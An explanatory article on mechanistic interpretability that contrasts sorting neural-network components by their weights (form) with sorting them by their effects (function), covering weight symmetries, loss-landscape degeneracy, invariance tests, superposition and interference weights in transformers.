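# Telling form from function in neural networks: sorting components by measurement when the weights are hard to read

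## What are form and function in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots all work this way. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure, rather than an engineer, changes them a little at a time until the outputs improve. The finished network may work very well, but its weights are tables of unlabeled numbers.

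Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation those tables carry out. Much of the work is sorting parts of a network into groups, as a biologist sorts cells. Researchers group the parts either by the numbers in each one (form) or by what each one contributes when the network runs (function). These two methods can group the same parts differently.

### Neurons, layers and the loss

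An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. Their weights form a weight matrix, with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. The layer computes *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of inputs, *W* the weight matrix, *b* the list of the neurons' constants, and *f* the nonlinear function. The numbers in *y* are the neurons' activations.

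Even small networks have a lot of weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) used a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), two layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs, and after training on 60,000 images it labels 96.7% of the test images correctly. Its first weight matrix alone has 32 × 784 = 25,088 weights. Each shows how strongly one pixel raises or lowers one neuron's input, but not what that neuron is for.

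The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over many examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. Training repeatedly works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change.

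### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, and much of the vocabulary for their parts comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. The running total of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far is called the residual stream. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

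In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, the stream has 768 numbers at each token position. Large models have thousands or tens of thousands. The choice of axes for the stream is arbitrary, because the model behaves the same if we rotate the stream along with all the matrices that read from it or write to it.

The layers come in two sorts. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") consist of ordinary neurons and treat each token position separately. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has four weight matrices, *W*<sub>Q</sub>, *W*<sub>K</sub>, *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub>. With *x*<sub>i</sub> for the residual stream at position *i*, the head does the following:

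1. It computes a value vector *v*<sub>j</sub> = *W*<sub>V</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub> at every position *j* up to the current one.
2. It mixes these vectors into *r*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>, where the attention pattern *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the share that position *i* takes from position *j*.
3. It adds *W*<sub>O</sub>*r*<sub>i</sub> to the stream at position *i*.

The two remaining matrices, *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub>, determine the shares. Each pair of positions gets a score, *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares, which are positive and add up to one.

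In these formulas *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> only ever appear multiplied together, and so do *W*<sub>O</sub> and *W*<sub>V</sub>. That leaves two matrices that matter. The QK matrix, *W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub>, fixes where the head looks, meaning which earlier positions it draws on. The OV matrix, *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub>, fixes what it writes to the stream once it has drawn on them. (Some papers treat vectors as rows and so write the products in the other order.)

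For example, in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the tokeniser often kept " Ralph", with a space in front, as one token, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in handling this split. At the token "R", the QK matrix gives a high score to an earlier " Ralph", and the OV matrix then raises the probability that "alph" comes next.

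The split between the two matrices also produces mistakes. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because QK links "keep" to "in" and "at", OV links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no part of the head handles all three words together. Someone who knew only the matrices could have predicted these mistakes.

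### The two definitions

A component is any part of a network that a researcher picks out for study, such as a neuron, an attention head or a single connection. Its form is what one can compute from the network's weights alone. Its function is what it does to the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. For example, the size of an attention head's OV matrix is part of the head's form. If removing the head makes the model worse at predicting French text, that effect is part of its function.

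One reason to state the inputs is that nobody can test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token texts. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, treats this as the basic obstacle to understanding a network from its behaviour. An experiment covers only the inputs tested. The weights are a finite description that covers every input, but they help only someone who can read them.

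A component's function can also change with the inputs. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Removing it should have little effect on a text in which no token repeats, because it has nothing to copy, but may matter a great deal on a text full of recurring names. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, warn that a component's role may change across tasks and contexts. They cite a precedent in biology, where the same circuit of neurons can do different jobs depending on the chemical signals around it. A label like "name-copying head" is therefore shorthand for a claim about a particular set of texts.

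Researchers usually establish a component's function by ablation. They remove or neutralise the component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and see how the network's output or loss changes.

### How far the comparison with brain cells goes

Neuroscientists have sorted neurons for much longer, mainly by anatomy, electrical behaviour, shape and molecular make-up. *Neuronal Connectivity as a Determinant of Cell Types and Subtypes* argues for adding wiring. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which maps the wiring of part of the fruit fly's brain, defines cell types by shape and wiring together. It acknowledges that the exact line between types is "inherently subjective", with some experts grouping cells that others would split.

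The different ways of sorting neurons tend to agree, though, so a neuron's shape is a fair guide to how it will fire. According to *Transcriptomic correlates of electrophysiological and morphological diversity*, the types biologists define by electrical activity correspond substantially to the types they define by shape, and both correspond to types based on gene expression.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, used methods from brain mapping to test whether something similar holds for attention heads. For each pair of heads, they computed a "structural connectivity" from the weights by multiplying the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK or OV matrix and measuring the size of the product. The product is large when the earlier head writes strongly in directions that the later head reads. They then ran the models on a fixed sample of text, recorded the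 length of each head's output vector at every token, and checked which heads' output lengths rose and fell together, after correcting for the size of the residual stream that all heads share.

Across whole models, the correlation between the two measures was close to zero, at −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M (a model of nearly the same design with different training) and +0.075 in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Within models, it varied with depth. In Pythia it was +0.40 in the first third of the layers and −0.07 in the last, while in GPT-2 Small it was +0.20 in both the middle and the last third. Form and activity may be only weakly related in these models, or the size of a matrix product may be too crude a measure of form. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

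Neural networks differ from brains in ways that mostly make them easier to study. A wiring map of a brain shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or even whether a connection excites or inhibits. In a network, researchers know every weight exactly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that they can record every neuron on millions of inputs without noise, remove or edit any part, and study the same network as their colleagues. For example, neuron 447 in layer 4c of the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars in every copy. Complete access does not guarantee understanding. He et al. note that a full map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* did not by itself explain how the worm behaves. But that map lacked the strengths of the connections, which a network's weights supply.

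Real neurons are easier to sort by form because they differ physically, in the length of their branches and in their chemistry. The neurons in a layer of an artificial network all follow the same formula and take the same number of inputs, and every attention head in GPT-2 Small has matrices of the same dimensions. These components differ only in the values of their weights, so anyone who wants to sort them by form must first decide what to compute.

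### Four kinds of measurement

| Measurement | What the researcher does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From weights alone | Computes a property of the matrices, such as the size of a product | The weights; no data |
| From activity | Runs the network and records when a component is active | The weights and a set of inputs |
| From intervention | Ablates or alters a component and measures the change in output or loss | The weights, inputs, a replacement for the component and an outcome to measure |
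| From the geometry of the loss | Shifts the weights slightly in many directions and sees how much the loss rises | The weights, data, a loss and a great many evaluations |

Measuring the weights alone reveals a component's form, while intervening on the network reveals its function. Form in this sense shows what a component could do. Li and colleagues state that their structural measure captures one head's capacity to influence another, and that this capacity may go unused on a given input.

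Activity fits neither definition. Brain-imaging researchers use "functional connectivity" to mean correlated activity, and Li and colleagues do too, but two heads may be active together because both respond to the same earlier layer. A neuron could fire on every French word without affecting the output. Activity can still be a good clue to function. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used interventions to find 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that help complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and sorted them into seven roles. When Li and colleagues grouped the model's heads only by correlated activity on ordinary text, 81–85% of the 26 fell in the main group for their role. Shuffled role labels gave about 66%, so the groups matched the roles better than chance, but only partly.

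The geometry of the loss is the least familiar of the four. A trained network usually has directions in which its weights can change with little effect on the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much of this freedom there is. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies a version of it to attention heads. Because the loss is an average over data, the same head can have a different coefficient on different data. The coefficient is therefore not strictly form, even though it describes the surroundings of a particular set of weights.

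### Are the matrices "inscrutable"?

People have long complained that a network's knowledge is a mass of meaningless numbers. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on the history of the idea, traces this complaint to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1988. Its best-known modern version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices". He argued that pictures of where a transformer directs its attention don't help us tell whether the system was planning to kill people. He also made a separate claim that even a reader who could decipher the numbers would probably find something too alien to translate into human concepts.

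Those who reject the description usually compare networks to compiled software. Olah points out that an executable file also looks like noise, yet engineers do reverse-engineer such files, including very large ones. They first need to know what the variables stand for. Likewise, a person can make sense of a weight only after understanding the activations on either side of it. *Reading Made-Up Minds* adds that people went from saying "nobody can write the weights by hand" to saying "nobody can understand them", which is a different claim. (Even the first claim now has exceptions for small networks.) The interpretability company Goodfire argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that nothing is hidden, since researchers can see every weight and every activation.

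People also disagree about where the difficulty comes from, though both sides could be right. Some defenders of deep learning argue that any system able to predict all of human writing would be hard to understand, whatever its parts, because it would have to contain so much. Interpretability researchers have replied that the matrices add to the difficulty, because networks pack several unrelated things into the same few numbers.

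Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the conventional wisdom for decades was that models were inscrutable "black boxes", and he credits interpretability research with changing that view. But most of the successes so far have come from reading activations. Language models can now name the game a small network plays when given its raw weights, although Goworek and colleagues found that they do this mostly by reading the input layer.

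The word "inscrutable" is only partly fair to the one-layer attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues. If you multiply a head's OV matrix out to the vocabulary on both sides, each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the score of a given output token. This leaves no mystery about the algorithm, but each head has about 2.5 billion such entries, far more than anyone can hold in mind. In deeper models with MLP layers, this method doesn't explain every weight, because many weights connect activations that nobody has named yet.

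## Why can one function be written in many different weight matrices?

A network's weights can usually be changed in infinitely many ways without changing its output on any input. Some of what a reader sees in a weight matrix is therefore an accident of the training run, just as a town's coordinates depend on where the mapmaker put the origin. Anyone who sorts components by form needs to know which numbers in the matrix are accidental.

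A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. The ones below come from the architecture, so they hold for any weights and any data.

### Reordering neurons

Suppose neuron *j* in a layer has incoming weights *w*<sub>j</sub>, constant *b*<sub>j</sub> and outgoing weights *a*<sub>j</sub>. The next layer receives the sum Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub>*f*(*w*<sub>j</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>j</sub>), and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping two neurons, along with their weights and constants, therefore leaves the sum unchanged. The swap exchanges two rows of one weight matrix and the matching two columns of the next. A layer of 1,024 neurons has 1,024! possible orders, or about 5 × 10<sup>2639</sup>.

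A neuron's position in its layer therefore gives no information about its function. Another training run of InceptionV1 could have put its car detector at any other index. The attention heads in a layer can also trade places. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a test of how well language models read and edit weights, shuffles the hidden dimensions of its test networks and applies rotations so that a language model can't rely on remembered positions.

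Unlike the hidden units, the network's inputs and outputs have a fixed order, because reordering the pixels of an image or the ten digits would change the task.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

The nonlinear function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*). If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by *c*, and its outgoing weights by 1/*c*, the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function.

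Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (3, 4), no constant and an outgoing weight of 2. On the input (1, 1), it computes 3 + 4 = 7 and passes on 14. Rescaling with *c* = 10 changes the incoming weights to (30, 40) and the outgoing weight to 0.2. The neuron now computes 70 and still passes on 14. The length of its incoming weight vector has grown from 5 to 50, but the network's output is the same.

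This matters to engineers who shrink networks by deleting the smallest weights, a method called magnitude pruning. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, tested it on ResNet-18, an image classifier, after rescaling the trained neurons by random factors. The rescaling didn't change the network's function, but magnitude pruning deleted different weights as a result, and accuracy fell sharply. Their alternative scores a weight by multiplying the weights along each input-to-output path that runs through it, then adding up the sizes of the products. Every *c* cancels with its 1/*c* within a product, so the method deletes the same weights however the neurons are rescaled.

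The two methods did equally well on the unmodified trained network, though, at every setting between 10% and 80% of weights deleted. So the raw size of a weight was a usable guide in that network, even though it isn't in general.

How much rescaling is possible depends on the nonlinear function. With tanh, only flipping the sign of both a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, allows no exact rescaling. Many newer models have gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of activations together, and one of those sets can be rescaled by any nonzero factor.

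### Changing the axes inside an attention head

An attention head uses *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> only through the product *W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub>. Choose any invertible matrix *A*, replace *W*<sub>Q</sub> with *AW*<sub>Q</sub>, and replace *W*<sub>K</sub> with *A*<sup>−T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub>, where *A*<sup>−T</sup> is the inverse of the transpose of *A*. The new product is

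*W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*A*<sup>T</sup>*A*<sup>−T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub> = *W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub>.

A 2 × 2 case shows how different the matrices can look. Write a matrix as a list of its rows, and start with *W*<sub>Q</sub> = *W*<sub>K</sub> = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Let *A* = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. Then:

- the new *W*<sub>Q</sub> is [[2, 1], [0, 1]];
- the new *W*<sub>K</sub> is [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 1]];
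- the new *W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub> is [[2, 0], [1, 1]] × [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], as before.

We can check this on two tokens with stream vectors (1, 1) and (2, 3). The original head gives them the score 1×2 + 1×3 = 5. The new head turns the vectors into (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the score is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. The new head still treats both numbers in the stream alike, though someone who saw only its *W*<sub>Q</sub> might conclude that it favours the first.

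The same trick works for the other two matrices. For any invertible *B*, replacing *W*<sub>V</sub> with *BW*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> with *W*<sub>O</sub>*B*<sup>−1</sup> leaves *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub> unchanged.

In GPT-2 Small, *A* and *B* are 64 × 64 matrices, so each head has 2 × 64² = 8,192 free dimensions, and the 144 heads together have about 1.18 million. Wang's *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* gives a consistent figure of over 1.1 million for a 110-million-parameter transformer. The free dimensions equal only about 1% of the parameter count, but changes along them can alter every entry of every attention head's weight matrices. In tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, permitted changes left the outputs the same to machine precision, while other changes caused large errors.

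Reordering a layer's internal dimensions preserves its function, whatever the weights, only if each head's dimensions stay together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a layer with two heads, each four dimensions wide. The eight internal dimensions have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, of which 1,152 keep each head's dimensions together and the other 39,168 mix the two heads. This makes the head, rather than a single dimension inside it, a real unit of the network.

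A theorem shows that a single attention layer has no further symmetries, under the mild conditions that its matrices have full rank and no two heads share a QK matrix. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and the choice of *A* and *B*. The layer's function therefore determines every head's QK and OV matrices, but not the four matrices that go into them. Tran, Bui and colleagues, some of whom had proved this theorem earlier, build on it in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026).

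### How rotary position encoding limits the freedom

GPT-2 marks a token's position by adding a vector to its embedding, which leaves all of these symmetries in place. Llama and many other recent models use rotary position encoding, which splits a head's query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The attention score becomes *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*RW*<sub>K</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>, where the rotation *R* depends on the distance between the two tokens.

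*R* now sits between *A*<sup>T</sup> and *A*<sup>−T</sup>, so they no longer cancel in general. Suppose the two tokens from the example are at a distance where *R* is a quarter turn, [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. The original matrices give a score of −1 and the altered ones give −5, so the two heads now compute different functions.

Tran and colleagues proved which changes survive under similar mild conditions. *A* may turn and stretch each pair of numbers separately, but it may not mix pairs or skew them. That leaves two free numbers per pair, so a head with 64 dimensions has 64 free dimensions in its queries and keys instead of 4,096. The freedom in *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> is untouched, because no rotation stands between them. (In models where several heads share one value matrix, Bento and Seabra (2026), in *GaugeQuant*, note that those heads must also share their change of axes.)

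A rotary head has a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens, so a measurement of form taken from the plain product *W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub> strictly applies only to a token's attention to itself.

### Rotating the residual stream

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary too, but normalisation layers make them harder to rotate. These layers bring the stream vector to a standard length before the next layer reads it, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which ties the gains to particular axes. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe the solution, which is to multiply the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating. (The older normalisation in GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which requires one more step of the same sort.) If *G* is the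 rotation, every matrix that reads from the stream is multiplied by *G*<sup>T</sup> on the right, and every matrix that writes to it by *G* on the left. A head's OV matrix becomes *GW*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub>*G*<sup>T</sup>. Everything that writes to the stream can also be scaled up by a common factor, since normalisation removes it.

Together, these symmetries can make similar networks look unrelated. Li and Shen took pairs of separately trained language models of the same design and blended each pair's weights in various proportions. They measured the barrier, which is how far the loss of the worst blend rises above the average loss of the two originals. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the barrier was 6.28, which puts the worst blend close to random guessing. It fell to 0.18 after they searched for the symmetry changes that made the blends work best. At a billion parameters,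 it fell from 4.60 to 0.23.

This doesn't show that the two models compute the same function, because the search used the loss of the blends as its target. Aligning the models only by the similarity of their weights barely helped (6.04 instead of 6.28). Tran and colleagues, who also aligned networks without using the loss, found no low-loss blends when they retrained whole models on large datasets. OLMo-7B, another language model, still had a much higher barrier under Li and Shen's search. Symmetry hides a good deal of similarity between some networks, but it is still unclear how much it hides in general.

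### Directions that do not matter on the training data

Some changes to the weights would alter the network's output on some possible inputs but not on its training data. These are cases of degeneracy, in which many different weight settings give the same or nearly the same loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that degeneracy is a central problem for reverse engineering, because weights that take no part in the computation obscure the ones that do.

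They first needed a definition of "no difference". The ordinary loss is too forgiving, since two networks can make different mistakes and have the same average. So they defined a behavioural loss,

*L*<sub>B</sub>(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>x</sub> ‖*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>θ*</sub>(*x*)‖²,

where θ* stands for the network's actual weights, θ for the altered ones, and the sum runs over the *n* training inputs. It is zero only if the altered network gives the same output on every one of them. They then described three structures inside a network that create free directions.

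The simplest reason is a fixed relation between activations. Suppose one neuron's activation is always twice another's on the training data. If we raise a next-layer neuron's weight on the larger activation by 1 and lower its weight on the smaller one by 2, its input stays the same. Each such relation creates one free direction for every neuron in the next layer. In the digit-reading network described earlier, a corner pixel that is black in every training image would free 32 weights, one for each neuron in the first layer.

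Free directions can also occur in a layer's output. If nothing later in the network responds to a direction in that output, the weights that write in that direction can change slightly without affecting the network's output, though large changes may still have an effect.

The remaining structure is a pair of ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same training inputs. Since they are always on or off together, the pair acts as a small linear network on that data. We can mix some of one neuron's incoming weights into the other's and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights, so there is no single right answer on that data about what each neuron detects. The same is true of two attention heads in one layer that always have the same attention pattern, because we can move part of one head's output to the other. The boundary between heads, which the exact symmetries preserve, can therefore also become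 partly arbitrary.

In the simplest case, we can subtract the number of free directions from the number of parameters to get an effective parameter count. The LLC extends this count to more complicated cases. Real networks rarely have the exact relations that create free directions, so the count depends on how much change in the output we treat as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to choose this cutoff is an open problem. Their derivations are also mostly for plain networks of neurons, and they do not expect their list to be complete.

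All of this freedom depends on the dataset. On an image with a white corner, changing those 32 weights would change the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that many training recipes include weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so pushes weights that do nothing towards zero. A network trained this way should largely ignore the unfamiliar pixel.

### The invariance test

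To test any measurement of form, one can apply an exact symmetry to the weights and measure again. If the result changes, the measurement reflects how the weights are written rather than the network itself. The table shows the results of this test for some common measurements, assuming that the normalisation gains have already been multiplied into the neighbouring matrices.

| Measurement | What changes it | What to use instead |
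|---|---|---|
| One entry of *W*<sub>Q</sub>, *W*<sub>K</sub>, *W*<sub>V</sub> or *W*<sub>O</sub> | New axes inside the head; rotating the stream | The products *W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub> |
| Length of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights | Rescaling the neuron | Incoming length times outgoing length |
| One entry of *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub> | Rotating the stream | The same matrix multiplied out to the vocabulary |
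| Singular values of *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub> | Only the overall scale of the stream | Their ratios |

Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. In the 2 × 2 example, the singular values of *W*<sub>Q</sub> change from 1 and 1 to about 2.29 and 0.87, while those of the product stay at 1 and 1. Rotating the stream changes the directions but not the factors. Multiplying out to the vocabulary also gives a result that rotation doesn't change, because each row and column then corresponds to a particular token, and the tokens stay fixed when the stream is rotated.

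Changing the axes inside the heads doesn't change the structural connectivity that Li, Han and colleagues computed, so something else must explain why that connectivity has a near-zero correlation with the heads' activity.

Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights are disturbed, and it can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes *y* = *abx*, with the loss (*ab* − 1)². The settings *a* = *b* = 1 and *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 give the same function, but the total curvature of the loss is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Researchers have long hoped that sharpness would predict how well a network does on new data, but in transformers it had turned out to predict very little. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) redefined sharpness so that the symmetries of attention no longer affect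 it, and found a strong correlation with performance on new data in both image and text models.

A measurement that fails the test can still be useful on one particular network, because training favours some equivalent weights over others. Bento and Seabra point out that rotations inside a head leave the weight decay penalty unchanged, but other changes of axes can alter it. In the 2 × 2 example, the sum of the squared weights rises from 4 to 7.5. For a ReLU neuron, weight decay favours incoming and outgoing weights of equal length. That may be why magnitude pruning worked on the ResNet until Gonon and colleagues rescaled it. But this information comes from the training recipe and may not carry over to a network trained differently.

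Two sets of weights that compute the same function can perform differently once a computer rounds them. Bento and Seabra compared two versions of LLaMA-2 7B that differed only in rotations that cancel out. At full precision, both had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 4.08. With the weights rounded to four bits, one had a perplexity of 13.22 and the other 5.45.

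Passing the test is a minimum requirement, and the test covers only known symmetries. Zhao and colleagues describe hidden symmetries in ReLU networks. For instance, a neuron with an incoming weight of zero outputs zero whether its constant is 0 or −1, and no reordering or rescaling connects those two settings. The test also misses degeneracy, which is a bigger gap. The singular values of *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub> partly reflect how strongly a head would respond to directions in which the stream never varies on real text, so two heads could do the same thing to every sentence in the training data and still have quite different singular values.

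## Why does a large weight not always mark an important connection?

Even a measurement that passes the invariance test can mislead a reader. For example, a table can show how much each input token in a one-layer model directly raises the score of each possible next token. Some of the largest numbers, which a reader would naturally look at first, connect tokens that never follow each other in the training text. This happens because the residual stream carries far more connections than it has room to keep separate.

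### Neurons with several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its weights are hard to interpret because each one carries the effects of these four unrelated kinds of text.

The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", and researchers usually think of it as a direction in activation space. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

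Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in tiny networks. Each network compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx*, then estimates the original list as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*). When the network had two dimensions for five features that were usually present, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

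One way to fit in all five is to point their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, so that any two are 72° or 144° apart. If each direction has length one, the readout for feature 1 is 1 when only feature 1 is present. When only another feature is present, the readout is a false signal, called interference, of cos 72° = 0.31 for a neighbouring feature or cos 144° = −0.81 for a far one.

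The ReLU turns the −0.81 into zero. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the other false signal but also lowers the true one from 1 to 0.69. If both neighbours are present at once, a false signal of 0.31 remains. That seldom happens when features are rare, so representing five features slightly imperfectly can give a lower loss than representing two perfectly.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. They therefore define superposition by the features' directions: the directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

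Bricken and colleagues give another case. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must handle four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.8. If it fires in two, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing overlaps.

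Researchers often train a transcoder to get units that are easier to interpret. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer that has many units, also called features. It predicts the layer's output from its input with only a few of these features active at a time.

### Virtual weights and why they interfere

No single weight connects two units in different layers of a transformer, because they communicate only through the residual stream. Multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix gives the direct connections between their units, which Elhage and colleagues called virtual weights. If the earlier unit writes the vector *d* and the later one reads with the vector *e*, the virtual weight between them is the dot product *e*·*d*.

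Many neurons share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers and those in the later layers each outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one.

Training can't set each virtual weight separately. In a model with 4,096 possible tokens and a 256-dimensional stream, the roughly 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to next tokens all come from two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers between them. Strengthening one useful connection changes many others, and those side effects can remain as long as the average loss falls.

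In the pentagon example, suppose each of the five features should affect only its own output, so the ideal matrix of connections has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. When the connections pass through two dimensions, the actual matrix *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* has five 1s and, as side effects, ten entries of 0.31 and ten of −0.81. The task contains no relation between features 1 and 3, but someone who saw only this matrix might conclude that feature 1 strongly suppresses feature 3. Usually the −0.81 makes no difference, because output 3 would have been zero anyway, but it wrongly lowers output 3 when both features are present.

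The −0.81 is an interference weight, a virtual weight that exists because of superposition and is irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. Such weights would remain even if we found perfectly interpretable features, because those features would still have to interact through the same narrow stream.

### A toy model with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used the 2022 networks to study this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose claims they ask readers to treat with low confidence. They trained a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, in which each feature was present 2% of the time. It has 10,000 virtual weights, and only the 100 that connect a feature to its own output belong to the intended circuit. Researchers rarely know which weights belong to the intended circuit in a trained network.

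A second network was then trained from a different random start and compared with the first, weight by weight. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still didn't.

Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in two language models that differed only in their random seed. Each model had a feature for Arabic script, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Both features strongly raised the scores of Arabic tokens, but their weights to most other tokens were largely unrelated. The researchers suspected that these other weights would ideally be zero but that superposition prevented this.

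Some features in the language models had real and interference weights of similar size, so we can't remove interference just by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues built a toy model in which the two kinds of weight also overlapped in size. It had 128 features and 16 dimensions, and its intended circuit was a random matrix of mostly zeros instead of simple copying. The model lost some of the realistic behaviour they wanted when they trained it until it stopped improving, so it may not be a good guide to fully trained networks.

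Interference can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have if the stream were wide enough. The second is based on removing each virtual weight in turn and measuring the change in the loss. A weight then counts as real if the loss rises noticeably without it.

Overlap isn't always harmful, which is a good reason to prefer a definition based on loss. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that the interference strengthens the right signal. For example, if texts about Paris usually mention France too, a "Paris" direction that slightly raises the readout for "France" will usually help. Weight decay and a very narrow stream both push networks towards such arrangements. A test that counted every overlap as noise would discard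 these useful connections.

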